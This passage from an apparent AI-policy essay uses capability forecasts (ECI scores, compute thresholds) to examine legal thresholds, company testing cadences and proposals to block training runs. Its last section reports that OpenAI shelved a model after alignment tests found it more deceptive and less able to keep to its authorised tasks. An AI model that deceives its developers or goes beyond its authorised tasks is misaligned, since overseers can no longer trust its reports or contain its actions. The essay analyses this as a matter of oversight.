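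The most cautious addition would be a forecast of the upper boundary that Zhang and colleagues used, which only 2% of models exceed. With the spread used above, 2% of models trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP would match a typical 10²⁵ FLOP model. A threshold at 5 × 10²³ FLOP would rarely miss a capable model but would cover many less capable ones. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP in May 2025. A threshold that low makes sense for requiring a short form or an automated test, but not for imposing the EU's full set of duties.

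A law could also use a capability forecast directly. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best, and at the recent pace a year is about 14 ECI points. The record on 28 July 2026 was 162.5, so the cut-off would have been 148.5. If the official expected Grok 4.7 to score 154, with a typical error of 3 points, the chance that it would count as frontier AI was about 97%. The official's two compute estimates, however, were on opposite sides of California's compute threshold. For an established developer, the score of its last model can be a better basis for a legal test than an outsider's guess at compute.

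### When companies run their own tests

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have policies that set danger thresholds. These policies must also set when to test. Earlier versions based this on *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted upwards for better algorithms. The table converts each company's trigger into ECI points, using the average slope from Ho and colleagues, and into the time the frontier would take to reach it at its recent pace.

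| Policy | Increase in effective compute that called for new tests | ECI points | Time at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2-fold | 2.8 | 2.4 months |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4-fold | 5.5 | 4.7 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6-fold | 7.2 | 6.1 months |

Anthropic also had a time limit of six months of post-training improvements, and Google DeepMind had one of three months, to account for progress that compute doesn't measure.

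Later versions rely less on such multiples. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, whatever its compute. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses early-warning tests and sets the alert level low enough that a model should not reach the danger threshold before the next round of tests. The company may test more often if progress speeds up. Anthropic's February 2026 policy introduced risk reports every three to six months.

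Setting an alert level still requires a forecast, because the company has to predict how far its models could advance between tests. If its models improve by 14 points a year and it tests every six months, they gain 7 points between tests. With a typical error of 3 points, the alert has to be about 12 points below the danger threshold to leave only a 5% chance that a model crosses the threshold unnoticed. Testing every three months would reduce that gap to about 8 points and lead to fewer false alarms.

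### Blocking a training run

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would let the US government block risky training. Frontier developers would also have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators inside the company. Amodei opposes a general pause but suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

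The wait depends little on forecasts, because the stronger model already exists and people can test it. At the recent pace, scores rise by 2 to 3.5 ECI points in 60 to 90 days, about the size of a typical forecasting error. A decision to block training before it starts has to rely on a forecast, and a false alarm would do far more harm than an unnecessary test. The government could reduce the uncertainty by asking for the developer's own scaling curve from smaller models. It could also approve a run in stages. A model trained with a tenth of the planned compute should score about 9 ECI points below the full one, and evaluators could test it before deciding whether the rest should go ahead. The test would still miss whatever post-training adds later.

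Such a power would favour established companies even if officials applied it fairly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the danger threshold is 172 on the ECI and that an established developer and a newcomer each plan a model with a predicted score of 165. The typical error is 3 points for the established developer, which has a long record, and 5 for the newcomer. The chance of crossing the threshold is then 1% for the established developer and 8% for the newcomer. If a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, the government should block any run with more than a 3.2% chance of crossing, so it would stop only the newcomer. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Sacks' charge is about motives, but this example gives some support to the worry about competition. Staged approval would help with this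 too, since a newcomer could use early results in place of a record.

Blocking training runs also makes forecasts harder to improve. If a regulator stops a run, nobody finds out what the model would have scored, so false alarms never appear in the data. The regulator could at least publish its forecasts for the runs it allows and compare them with the models' actual scores.

### A fault that no capability forecast would show

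OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

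A metadata baseline would have predicted that the model was very capable, and nothing in these reports suggests otherwise. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is one of the top two models on the ECI. OpenAI released one of the two models and held back the other, although they had the same developer, nearly the same name and planned release dates only weeks apart. Any rule based on those facts would give almost the same forecast for both.

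Adding alignment results to the baseline would be difficult because companies publish few details about the models they shelve. A database of released models mostly contains models that passed their developers' checks, so a rule fitted to it would underestimate how common failures like this one are. A compute threshold has the advantage of applying whether or not anyone foresaw the fault. If OpenAI intended to sell GPT-6.1 Astra in Europe and trained it with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the company already had a legal duty to evaluate the model and reduce its risks before it knew anything was wrong.
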